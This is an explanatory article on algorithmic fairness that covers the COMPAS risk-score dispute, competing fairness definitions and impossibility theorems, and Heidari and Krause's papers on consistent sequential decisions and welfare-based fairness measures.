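# Andreas Krause and Hoda Heidari on algorithmic fairness

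## What is algorithmic fairness, and what did Krause and Heidari write about it?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies what it would mean for a computer system to treat people fairly when it makes or guides decisions about them. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Andreas Krause, a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, and Hoda Heidari, who worked with him there as a postdoctoral researcher, wrote several papers on the subject between 2018 and 2021. By the time they started, researchers had proposed a handful of mathematical definitions of fairness and had proved that some of the most attractive ones contradict each other.

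Most of these systems use supervised learning. For example, a lender collects records of past borrowers. Each record contains some features (income, debts, years in the job) and a true label, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for one that makes few errors on those records. This rule is the model. Given a new applicant's features, it produces a predicted label, or a score that the lender turns into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off.

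This procedure does not control who bears the errors. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) say that the obvious precaution of deleting race and sex from the data is ineffective, because other features often carry the same information. A postcode, for example, can indicate a person's race.

### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers had worked on the problem for years before 2016, but the case of COMPAS turned it into a large field. COMPAS is a commercial tool, then sold by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The score is based on 137 questions, none about race. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that described how judges used COMPAS. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen a man's high scores threw out his plea deal and sentenced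 him to two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. It reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of black defendants.

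Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, pointing out that roughly the same share of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend in both groups (63% of black and 59% of white defendants, by ProPublica's own count). A flag therefore predicted reoffending about equally well whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had calculated correctly but were using different definitions of fairness, and it was not obvious in 2016 that a tool could not satisfy both. The case is still a standard example. In *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the (Un)fairness of Artificial Intelligence*, Starke, Blanke and colleagues (2025) cite a risk algorithm used at US courts among the prominent cases.

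### Five definitions and one loan model

A made-up lender makes the definitions easier to compare. It has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would. The share of a group who would repay is its base rate. The lender's model approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the non-repayers in each group.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
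| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would not repay | 40 | 64 |

*Statistical parity* requires the favourable prediction to be equally common in each group. If Ŷ = 1 means approval and Z is the group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B). The lender fails it, with 50% approved in A and 32% in B. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet this condition by approving the same percentage of each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. They also object that it rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. In the lending example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 50 people in A and 20 in B.

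*Equality of odds* compares people who share a true label Y. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, Z = B) for both repayers and non-repayers, so the false positive rate must be the same in both groups, and so must the false negative rate. Here a false positive is an approved applicant who does not repay, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Both rates are 20% in both groups, so the lender meets this condition. (In the COMPAS case a positive is a prediction of reoffending, so the false positive is the error that hurts the person.) Hardt and colleagues call the condition "equalized odds" and also propose a weaker version that covers only the people who would repay.

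*Equal accuracy* requires the same share of correct predictions in each group. The predictions meet this definition, with 80 out of 100 correct in both groups. But group A's errors are 10 mistaken approvals and 10 mistaken refusals, while group B's are 16 mistaken approvals and 4 mistaken refusals. Equal accuracy does not reflect this difference.

*Predictive value parity* compares people with the same predicted label, rather than the same actual outcome, and requires that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, Z = B). This is close to the standard Northpointe defended, though Northpointe's version covered only the people flagged as high risk. The lender is far from meeting it, since 80% of approved applicants repay in A but only 50% in B, and 20% of refused applicants would have repaid in A but only about 6% in B.

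All four of these are group definitions, and a lender can satisfy them while treating particular people absurdly, since only the averages count. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Fairness Through Awareness*, applies to every pair of people instead. Its ingredients are a distance d(x, y) between persons x and y, small when the two are similar for the task at hand, and a decision rule M that may use chance, so that each person gets a probability of each outcome. The requirement is

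D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With yes-or-no decisions and the simplest choice of D, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval. The counts in the table cannot settle whether the lender meets this condition, because they leave out how similar any two applicants are.

Defining the distance is difficult because somebody has to decide how alike, say, a nurse with debts and a shopkeeper without them are for the purposes of a loan. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, with the result open to public debate. They concede that justifying access to such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework. A rule can also satisfy the condition in a useless way, by giving everybody the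 same chance, so they look for the rule that minimises the decision-maker's losses among all those that meet the condition.

### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

The lender's split record, passing on error rates and failing on predictive values, is not the result of a badly built model. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one identity. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that turn out correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

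FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2, the false positive rate in each group. Suppose the lender wants approval to mean an 80% chance of repayment in group B too. If it still approves 80% of B's repayers, B's false positive rate must fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. A non-repayer in A would then be four times as likely to get a loan as a non-repayer in B. The lender can't reach its 80% target while keeping B's false positive rate at 20%, because it would approve 16 non-repayers from B, and even if it also approved all 20 repayers, only 56% of those approved would repay. When base rates differ, a model can't have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups, except in extreme cases such as a model that never errs.

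The same holds for COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants must be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The observed ratio was about 1.9, larger mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Much of the disparity ProPublica found therefore follows from the property Northpointe cited in its defence. The disparity can still do harm, because Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead directly to unequal punishment. The base rates are also somewhat suspect, since "reoffended" in these data means a new recorded arrest or charge, which depends on policing as well as behaviour.

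Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no predictions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The two balance conditions require that people who turn out positive get the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

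A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let s₁ be the average score of people in the group who are actually positive and s₀ that of people who are actually negative. Then p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁). Balance makes s₁ and s₀ the same for both groups, so p must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. Even if the conditions hold only approximately, base rates must be almost equal or predictions almost perfect.

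Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one condition over another, and they note that the theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. The theorem leaves open how a lender or a court should choose which kind of fairness to give up if it has to give one up.

### The papers

Three papers by Heidari and Krause take up parts of this problem. Heidari is first author and Krause last author of each.

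- Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, ask whether an algorithm that decides on people one at a time, and learns as it goes, can treat similar people who arrive close together alike without learning much more slowly. The two wrote this one alone.
- Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing which of the affected people they would turn out to be. The co-authors are Claudio Ferrari of ETH Zurich and Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.
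- Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, ask what one must believe about what people deserve in order to endorse each of the group definitions. Gummadi is again a co-author, with Michele Loi of the University of Zurich. The paper appeared at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in 2019.

Two follow-up studies examined lay people's judgments rather than theory. The first was *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019).

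Heidari came to ETH Zurich after a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania. She spent two years at ETH as a postdoctoral fellow, collaborating with Krause, according to *Hoda Heidari*, a University of Illinois profile written after she had moved to Cornell. At Cornell she worked with Jon Kleinberg, one of the three researchers behind the theorem on risk scores. She later joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University. Krause's research is broader, and fairness is one of its many subjects. He leads ETH's Learning & Adaptive Systems Group, according to *Andreas Krause*, an L4DC conference biography.

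Krause has discussed fairness on his own at least once, in the ETH Board interview *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*. He named discrimination among the harms of current technology that concern him, and said, "The answer to an ethical question cannot be purely technical in nature." He added that computer scientists alone cannot settle how to build a system that reaches fair decisions in general. The FAT* paper likewise leaves it to stakeholders and experts in each field to decide what people are accountable for. Krause did not discuss particular definitions of fairness in the interview, so the evidence for his views on those is the joint papers. Author order does not show who contributed which idea, but Heidari's profile describes a series of articles on fairness and theories of distributive justice as her own research programme, which suggests that she contributed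 a good deal to the philosophical direction.

### The data

All three papers include experiments on Communities and Crime, a public dataset that combines social and economic facts about 1,994 communities in the United States, such as average family income, with policing and crime figures from 1995. The task is a regression problem, predicting the number of violent crimes per head, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. In the NeurIPS and FAT* papers they also flip the scale so that a higher value is better, and they treat a community as belonging to the protected group if more than half its residents are African American, Hispanic or Asian. The "individuals" in these experiments are whole communities. Nobody used the models to make decisions about them, and in the FAT* paper the researchers only hypothesise that crime predictions would affect things like police resources and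 property values.

Only the NeurIPS paper uses the COMPAS data. It covers the 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants in one of ProPublica's filtered samples, 5,278 people in all. The features include age, gender, race, the number of prior offences and the severity of the charge, and the label records whether the person reoffended within two years. Heidari and colleagues leave out the COMPAS scores and train their own models on the defendants' records, so their results do not test Northpointe's product. For a yes-or-no task, the IJCAI paper uses Adult Income, another public dataset, and reports only that the trends were very similar to those on Communities and Crime.

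## Can an algorithm treat similar people alike while it is still learning?

Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness assumes a finished decision rule that covers everybody at once. But many lenders and employers assess applicants one at a time, give each a final answer, and update the model as outcomes come in. One applicant may score 0.3 on Monday and a near-identical one 0.7 on Tuesday, only because the lender retrained the model overnight. Both versions of the model may be individually fair even though the two applicants were treated very differently. Researchers had already studied fairness in algorithms that learn as they go, but their definitions did not compare decisions made at different times. *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making* proposes a fairness condition that makes this comparison, and an algorithm that meets it.

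### The legal motive

Disparate treatment, in United States law, means treating similarly situated people unequally because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Machine learning researchers had mostly taken it to mean using the protected trait as a model input. Heidari and Krause point out that an employer can easily avoid this by deleting the trait, and that such direct evidence is rarely available. Plaintiffs most commonly rely on circumstantial evidence. A qualified applicant shows that the employer treated similarly situated people without the trait better, for example by rejecting her and then continuing to look for applicants with equal qualifications. An employer might therefore want an algorithm that treats similar people alike.

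The condition matches the law only loosely, because it does not refer to protected traits. It applies to two white men as much as to a white man and a black man, so in that respect it is stricter than the law. But it protects people only as far as the measure of similarity is sound. If the measure includes postcode, and postcode correlates with race, the algorithm can give black and white applicants very different scores without violating the condition. Gupta and Kamble (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, raise this concern about postcodes, education and taste in music.

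*Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) gives a definition closer to the legal wording. Once a person's other features are known, also knowing the protected trait must not change the probability of any output. A model that gives nearly identical people very different scores passes this test if it doesn't use race, but fails Heidari and Krause's. Their condition captures the comparison a claimant makes in court, but not the reason for the unequal treatment.

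### The condition

Number the applicants 0, 1, 2 and so on. Applicant t has features xₜ, and the algorithm outputs a prediction ŷₜ between 0 and 1, then observes the true label. As in Dwork and colleagues' definition, a distance d says how different two people are for the task at hand. A sequence of predictions is consistent if, for any two applicants s and t who are at most K arrivals apart,

|ŷₛ − ŷₜ| ≤ d(xₛ, xₜ) + γ.

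The constant γ is a tolerance. With γ = 0.1, even two identical people inside the window may get predictions 0.1 apart.

When the prediction is a number, such as a salary or a loan amount, the condition compares the numbers people receive. Heidari and Krause argue that people care mainly about their outcome, not the probabilities behind it. For yes-or-no decisions, however, comparing outcomes can make learning impossible, so the condition compares only each person's probability of a yes. If two identical applicants each have a 50% chance of getting a job, one can be hired and the other rejected. This weakens the legal argument a good deal, since hiring is the paper's example and a rejected applicant would compare outcomes.

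### The algorithm

The algorithm, Consistently Follow The Leader, works with any standard learning method and adjusts only what comes out of it. For each new applicant it does the following:

1. It trains a model on everyone seen so far and computes the model's prediction for the newcomer.
2. For each of the last K applicants, it computes the range that the condition allows, which is that applicant's prediction plus or minus (distance + γ).
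3. It finds the interval where all these ranges overlap.
4. It outputs the model's prediction if that lies in the interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
5. It observes the newcomer's true label and adds it to the training data.

Suppose K = 2 and γ = 0.1. One of the last two applicants got 0.6 and is at distance 0.05 from the newcomer, so the newcomer can get anything from 0.45 to 0.75. The other got 0.5 and is at distance 0.1, which allows 0.3 to 0.7. These ranges overlap from 0.45 to 0.7, so if the model predicts 0.8, the newcomer gets 0.7.

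The algorithm never gets stuck, because the ranges always overlap. Take two earlier applicants, i and j. Their predictions already satisfy the condition, so they differ by at most d(xᵢ, xⱼ) + γ. The distance must obey the triangle inequality, so d(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at most i's distance to the newcomer plus j's distance to the newcomer. The two predictions therefore differ by at most the sum of those two distances plus γ. Each applicant's range extends from their prediction by their distance to the newcomer plus γ, so the two ranges overlap by at least γ. If every two intervals on a line overlap by at least γ, then all of them share a stretch at least that long.

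### How much consistency slows learning

Let N be the number of examples the underlying learning method needs to find, with high probability, a model whose error is close to the lowest in its family. The paper proves that Consistently Follow The Leader needs at most N + K/γ arrivals before it can follow such a model for good. It finds the model after N arrivals, just as it would without the condition. Its outputs then take up to K/γ more arrivals to match the model's, because earlier predictions constrain them.

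The proof tracks the gap between the algorithm's output and the final model's prediction. Suppose K = 1 and the last output was too high. If the next output still can't match the model's prediction, the algorithm lowers it by d + γ, the most the condition allows, where d is the distance between the two applicants. The theorem assumes that the final model is itself fair, so its prediction falls by at most d from one applicant to the next. The gap therefore shrinks by at least γ with each such arrival. It starts at no more than 1, so it closes within 1/γ arrivals. For a larger K, the largest gap in the window shrinks by at least γ every K arrivals, so it closes within K/γ arrivals.

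In the paper's worst case, every applicant is identical and would repay, but the algorithm starts with no data and predicts 0 for applicant 0. Once it receives the true label, the model is right about everyone. With K = 10 and γ = 0.2, applicants 1 to 10 still get only 0.2, because applicant 0 is in their window. Applicants 11 to 20 get 0.4, the next ten get 0.6, and the ten after that get 0.8. Applicant 41 is the first after the mistake to get 1, a delay within the theorem's limit of 50.

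The same example shows why K must be finite. If each prediction had to be consistent with every earlier one, all later predictions would stay within 0.2 of the first, and the error would never fall below 0.8. A finite K avoids this, but it also lets the algorithm treat identical people completely differently if they arrive far enough apart, as happened with applicant 0, who got 0, and applicant 41, who got 1.

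Heidari and Krause conclude that consistency does not significantly slow learning. That is reasonable for a short window, but K is the window's length in arrivals, not days. A bank with 1,000 applicants a day needs a K of about 1,000 just to cover people who apply on the same day. With γ = 0.05, the bound is then 20,000 extra arrivals.

The theorem also requires every model in the family to be nearly fair already. For any two people, a model's predictions may differ by at most their distance plus a constant η, and η must be smaller than γ. The bound K/γ applies when η = 0. The general bound is K/(γ − η), so with K = 10 and γ = 0.2, raising η from 0 to 0.1 doubles the limit from 50 to 100. If η is larger than γ, the guarantee no longer holds. Even the final model then breaks the condition, and the algorithm has to keep correcting it indefinitely.

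### The experiments

In the main experiment, Heidari and Krause predicted violent crime in the Communities and Crime data with lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They put η at about 0.8 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the theory does not apply there, so the result is purely empirical.

They compared their algorithm with a baseline that retrains in the same way but outputs the model's prediction unadjusted. With γ fixed at 0.5, the algorithm's error grew as K increased. With K fixed at 10, the error grew as γ decreased. The error was much more sensitive to γ than to K. Overall, they judged the algorithm's performance comparable to the baseline's. Even for communities next to each other in the sequence, the baseline met the consistency condition only when γ was above 0.8.

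This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. A γ of 0.5 lets two identical communities differ by half the scale. Since η was so high, some of the inconsistency probably came from the models themselves and not from retraining, the problem the paper addresses. A separate test added constraints on every pair of communities during training to make the models fair in advance. The error rose as the constraints became tighter.

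### Reception, and the problem of early mistakes

Zhang and Liu's survey, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (2020), describes Heidari and Krause's paper and Gupta and Kamble's work as ways of treating similar people alike when they arrive at different times. Later papers often mention only Gupta and Kamble's work. For example, *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) credits Gupta and Kamble and an earlier paper by Joseph and colleagues with extending individual fairness to sequential decisions.

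Gupta and Kamble name Heidari and Krause's paper as one of the two closest to their own, but the two pairs differ on whether the passage of time can justify unequal treatment. Gupta and Kamble argue that "time is inherently not a valid basis for allowing discriminatory decisions", because if it were, a lender could favour someone from one group and later turn down a similar person from another. They are objecting to the general idea of treating time as a feature, but the objection also applies to a window of K arrivals.

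They consider two conditions without a window. Fairness across time requires similar treatment for similar people whenever they arrive. They prove that under this condition, except in trivial cases, the decision-maker's losses from early mistakes grow in proportion to the number of people, for much the same reason that K must be finite. Fairness in hindsight requires only that each person do at least about as well as similar people before them. The table applies all three conditions to a run of identical applicants when the first decision is at the wrong extreme.

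| Condition | If the first decision was too harsh | If the first decision was too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (K = 10, γ = 0.2) | Right from applicant 41 | Right from applicant 41 |
| Fairness across time | Never right | Never right |
| Fairness in hindsight | Right from applicant 1 | Never right |

Since generous mistakes are permanent under fairness in hindsight, Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, starts low. A bank that doesn't know whether young or old borrowers are riskier gives everybody the same small loan until it can tell from repayments. It then switches to the best fair rule that gives nobody less than that amount. The bank learns little from tiny first loans because hardly anyone defaults on them, but larger ones commit it to lending at least that much to bad risks for ever. If the information in a loan is proportional to its size, the right starting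 loan for 10,000 applicants is about 1% of the maximum, and the average loss per applicant tends to zero as the number of applicants grows.

Both approaches treat some people worse because the algorithm is still learning. Under consistency, forty applicants get predictions that are too low when the model could already make better ones, only because the algorithm misjudged someone before them. Under Gupta and Kamble's scheme, early applicants get far smaller loans than identical people who apply later. The scheme's definition does not count the early applicants as wronged, though they might well disagree. Consistency at least limits how abruptly treatment can change.

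### Unknown distances and unseen outcomes

Heidari and Krause's algorithm needs somebody to supply the distance, which is still a difficulty. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) still treats identifying who is similar to whom as central to individual fairness. One line of research replaces the formula with a person. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020), an auditor looks at the decisions and points out a pair of people whom the algorithm treated too differently, without having to state a general rule. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) studies how to combine the views of several auditors.

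The algorithm also needs the true label of every applicant, including those it turns down, but a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In the worst case above, a lender that refused applicant 0 would not discover its mistake, and the climb from 0 to 1 would not begin. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) addresses both problems. Its algorithm sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, and a panel of auditors reports a pair as unfair when a chosen share of the panel agrees. Bechavod and Roth prove that the algorithm does nearly as well in the long run as the best fair policy, in both accuracy and fairness. But the auditors compare only people who arrive in the same round. The policy can change before the next round, so the two applicants on Monday and Tuesday can still be treated differently.

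To learn about refused applicants, a lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse, which can conflict with treating similar people alike. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that a system that experiments like this may make different decisions on identical inputs. They think this could breach European non-discrimination law, depending on whom a court accepts as a legitimate comparator, and they call for further legal analysis. Heidari and Krause made a similar argument from American law eight years earlier. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a lender, a method that also estimated the profits and losses on refused loans reduced disparities between groups with little or no loss of profit. They did not test whether it treated similar individuals consistently.

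Heidari and Krause also assume that applicants are independent draws from a population that never changes, but a refused loan can affect someone's next application. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, model such effects and cite evidence that when a decision-maker ignores them, group fairness constraints can make unfairness worse. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, note more generally that whether a decision is fair often depends on earlier decisions, and study how much of that history an algorithm has to remember.

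Storing every past decision has become practical, at least for detecting problems. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compares each new decision with all earlier ones and raises an alarm when it differs too much from the decision on a similar case. The tool handled models with more than 350 million parameters in at most a few seconds per decision. It lists the conflicting cases for human experts, but someone still has to decide which decision was wrong. It doesn't change the new decision, so the model's early mistakes don't worsen the decisions for later applicants.

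## Can fairness be judged by what people would choose without knowing their own place?

A lender that refuses every applicant satisfies statistical parity, equality of odds and individual fairness. These definitions require some form of equal treatment, but they set no standard for how well anyone fares. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari and colleagues propose a measure that does. The designer imagines being one of the people the model will decide about, without knowing which one, and picks the model that offers that person the best prospects.

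### The case against equality alone

The paper's main example compares made-up models that each give five people some benefit, such as a salary. Model A gives everyone 0.8. Model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A is better by any measure of inequality, because everyone gets the same amount. But four of the five people are at least 12% better off under D, and the fifth loses only 0.02.

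Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because one can make people equal by making the better-off worse off. The objection is even clearer if A gives everyone 0.78. Four people are then worse off than under D and nobody is better off, but A still has less inequality.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, trained models on the Adult Income data while limiting how strongly the models' scores could vary with sex. They measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who got the favourable label. They proved that a stricter limit can reduce both groups' welfare while increasing the model's error, and they found cases of this in the data.

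### Benefit and social welfare

A person's benefit b(y, ŷ) depends on their true label y and predicted label ŷ, scaled so that higher is better for the person. The benefit is high if the prediction is better than the true label and low if it is worse. For numerical predictions, the paper uses b = ŷ − y + 1, so someone whose true value is 0.6 and who gets 0.5 has a benefit of 0.9. For yes-or-no predictions, the designer assigns a number to each of the four combinations of true and predicted label. In the COMPAS experiment, where the favourable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend, a correct prediction is worth 1, a wrongly unfavourable one 0 and a wrongly favourable one 1.5.

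Social welfare is then the average of the benefits raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

W = (b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α) / n.

Because α is below 1, extra benefit adds less to a person's utility the more benefit they already have. With α = 0.5, raising the benefit from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5 to the person's utility, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.13. The table shows all four models in the paper's example.

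| Model | Benefits | Average | Lowest | Social welfare (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

When two models have the same average, the more equal one scores higher, so A beats B and C beats D. But D beats A because its average is so much higher.

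The formula comes from welfare economics, where four conditions lead to it:

- Monotonicity: if everyone is better off, welfare is higher.
- Symmetry: it does not matter which person gets which benefit.
- Independence of unconcerned people: if someone gets the same benefit from two models, the size of that benefit does not affect which model ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's benefit by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

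Any continuous measure that meets the first three conditions adds up some function of each person's benefit, b. If it also meets the fourth, that function must be b^α for a positive α, ln b for α = 0, or −b^α for a negative α. Under a fifth condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle, welfare must rise when a better-off person gives a worse-off one less than half the gap between them. This restricts α to values below 1. Inequality measures satisfy neither monotonicity nor independence of unconcerned people, which Heidari and colleagues regard as the fundamental difference from their own measure.

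These conditions also allow α to be zero or negative, so restricting it to between 0 and 1 is a further choice. The restriction helps in practice on COMPAS, where a single benefit of 0 would otherwise make welfare minus infinity.

The conditions also don't settle how to turn predictions into benefits. Multiplying all benefits by a positive constant doesn't change how models rank, but adding a constant can, and the formula ŷ − y + 1 adds 1. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that there is no clearly neutral way to convert a model's losses into utilities, and shows that as the added constant grows, measures of this kind approach a plain average. Suppose one model gives one person 0.9 too little and another 0.9 too much, while a second model gives both 0.1 too little. With α = 0.5, the second model scores higher, at 0.949 against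 0.847. If the formula added 10 instead of 1, the first would score higher, at 3.159 against 3.146.

Cousins therefore combines each group's losses directly, giving extra weight to large losses. In an experiment on the Adult Income dataset, increasing this weight first helped mainly Black people and then Native Americans, two groups with high losses. But for small groups, the model did noticeably worse on new data than on the training data.

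Defining benefit relative to the true label has a more basic problem. A defendant correctly predicted to reoffend gets a benefit of 1, and so does one correctly predicted not to, even though the first may go to jail and the second may go home. Someone who did not know which defendant they would be would hardly be indifferent between the two. The measure makes sense only if the true label shows what a person ought to get, an assumption that the FAT* paper examines.

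### Rawls or Harsanyi?

The paper defends its measure by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls imagined people who must agree on the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, race, talents or even values. He argued that they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. In the paper's own example, maximin favors A over D, the opposite of the paper's measure, because the lowest benefit is 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D.

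The thought experiment is Rawls's, but the averaging is closer to the approach of the economist John Harsanyi, a critic of Rawls. Harsanyi argued that people who don't know their own position should treat every position as equally likely and maximise their expected utility. They would then choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, which is what the paper's formula calculates. People choosing this way can still be cautious about benefits, because utility rises more slowly as benefit grows. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) also describes the paper's measure as a utilitarian sum.

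Harsanyi considered maximin irrational, and it is easy to find cases where it is. If one lottery pays either 0 or 100 and another pays either 0.01 or 1, maximin picks the second. Rawls discussed lotteries like these and agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. Rawls defended it only when three conditions hold:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- Maximin guarantees an acceptable result, and the chooser cares little about gaining more.
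- The other options could turn out intolerably.

Rawls thought that choosing the principles of a society meets all three. The choice is permanent, and people could lose their freedom of religion if it turns out badly. Even someone who enjoys gambling has good reason to protect against that loss.

Most choices between models are not like this. A lender can estimate how many applicants will end up in each position, and it can replace a bad model next year. On the COMPAS data, maximin would also rank almost all realistic models equally, because any model that wrongly predicts that even one person will reoffend has a lowest benefit of 0. Harsanyi's rule therefore suits the paper's purpose better, though the case for Rawls's is stronger when a mistake can put someone in prison.

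The two rules are also ends of one scale. An α of 1 gives the plain average, and as α goes to minus infinity the ranking approaches maximin, with ties settled by the next-worst-off person. In the example, A overtakes D only when α falls to about −64. Heidari and colleagues use values between 0 and 1, which are far from Rawls's maximin rule.

The thought experiment does not determine α. People may reasonably want less risk in bail decisions than in film recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm. The paper allows in principle for people with different attitudes to risk, but in practice it uses one α for everybody. It describes how rational people should choose, and leaves how they actually judge such choices to future work. Heidari later co-wrote a related paper, *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021).

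### Training a model with a welfare floor

To train a fair model, Heidari and colleagues minimise its prediction error while requiring social welfare to be at least τ, a floor that the designer sets. They can't maximise welfare alone, because the best model would then give everybody the favourable label, or the highest possible number. Their welfare measure doesn't account for scarcity. If a bank has money for only 50 loans, welfare still rises until all 200 applicants have one. (Hu and Chen's version of the problem includes a budget.) Only the error term limits how many favourable predictions the model makes, so the results depend heavily on τ, and the veil of ignorance doesn't determine what τ should be.

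One of the paper's propositions shows the floor's effect when a linear model can predict every true value exactly. Everyone then has a benefit of 1, so welfare is 1. If the designer sets τ = 1.1 with α = 0.5, the predictions have to rise. Raising them all equally adds the least error, because squared error penalises one large increase more than several small ones, and extra benefit adds less to welfare when it goes to someone who already has more. The optimal model adds τ^(1/α) − 1 to every prediction, which is 1.1² − 1 = 0.21. Everyone's benefit becomes 1.21, and its square root is the required 1.1.

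This meets the floor without changing the differences between people's predictions. If the average prediction was 0.3 higher in one group than in another, it remains 0.3 higher.

The paper describes its method as easy to compute, which is correct for numerical predictions with a linear model. The problem is then convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted models is also permitted and the error has no misleading local minimum. Standard software can therefore find the best model efficiently.

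The guarantee of an exact and efficient solution does not cover the yes-or-no version. Welfare there depends on which side of a cut-off each person's score falls, which makes the constraint non-convex. Heidari and colleagues replace the label with the score divided by 5, but scaling up all the model's weights equally could then raise welfare without changing any decision. To prevent this, they require the vector of weights to have length 1. Such vectors form the surface of a sphere, and the midpoint between two points on a sphere lies inside it, so this condition isn't convex either.

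### Does more welfare mean less inequality?

Heidari and colleagues also claim that a welfare floor often limits inequality between individuals. They measure inequality with the Atkinson index, which compares the average benefit with the benefit that would produce the same welfare if everybody had it. For model D with α = 0.5, the second figure is 0.996², or 0.992, and the average is 1, so the index is 1 − 0.992/1 = 0.008. For A and C it is zero. They prove that when two models have the same average benefit, the one with higher welfare has a lower Atkinson index (with the index's parameter β set to 1 − α). When the averages differ, the model with higher welfare can have the higher index, as D does compared with A.

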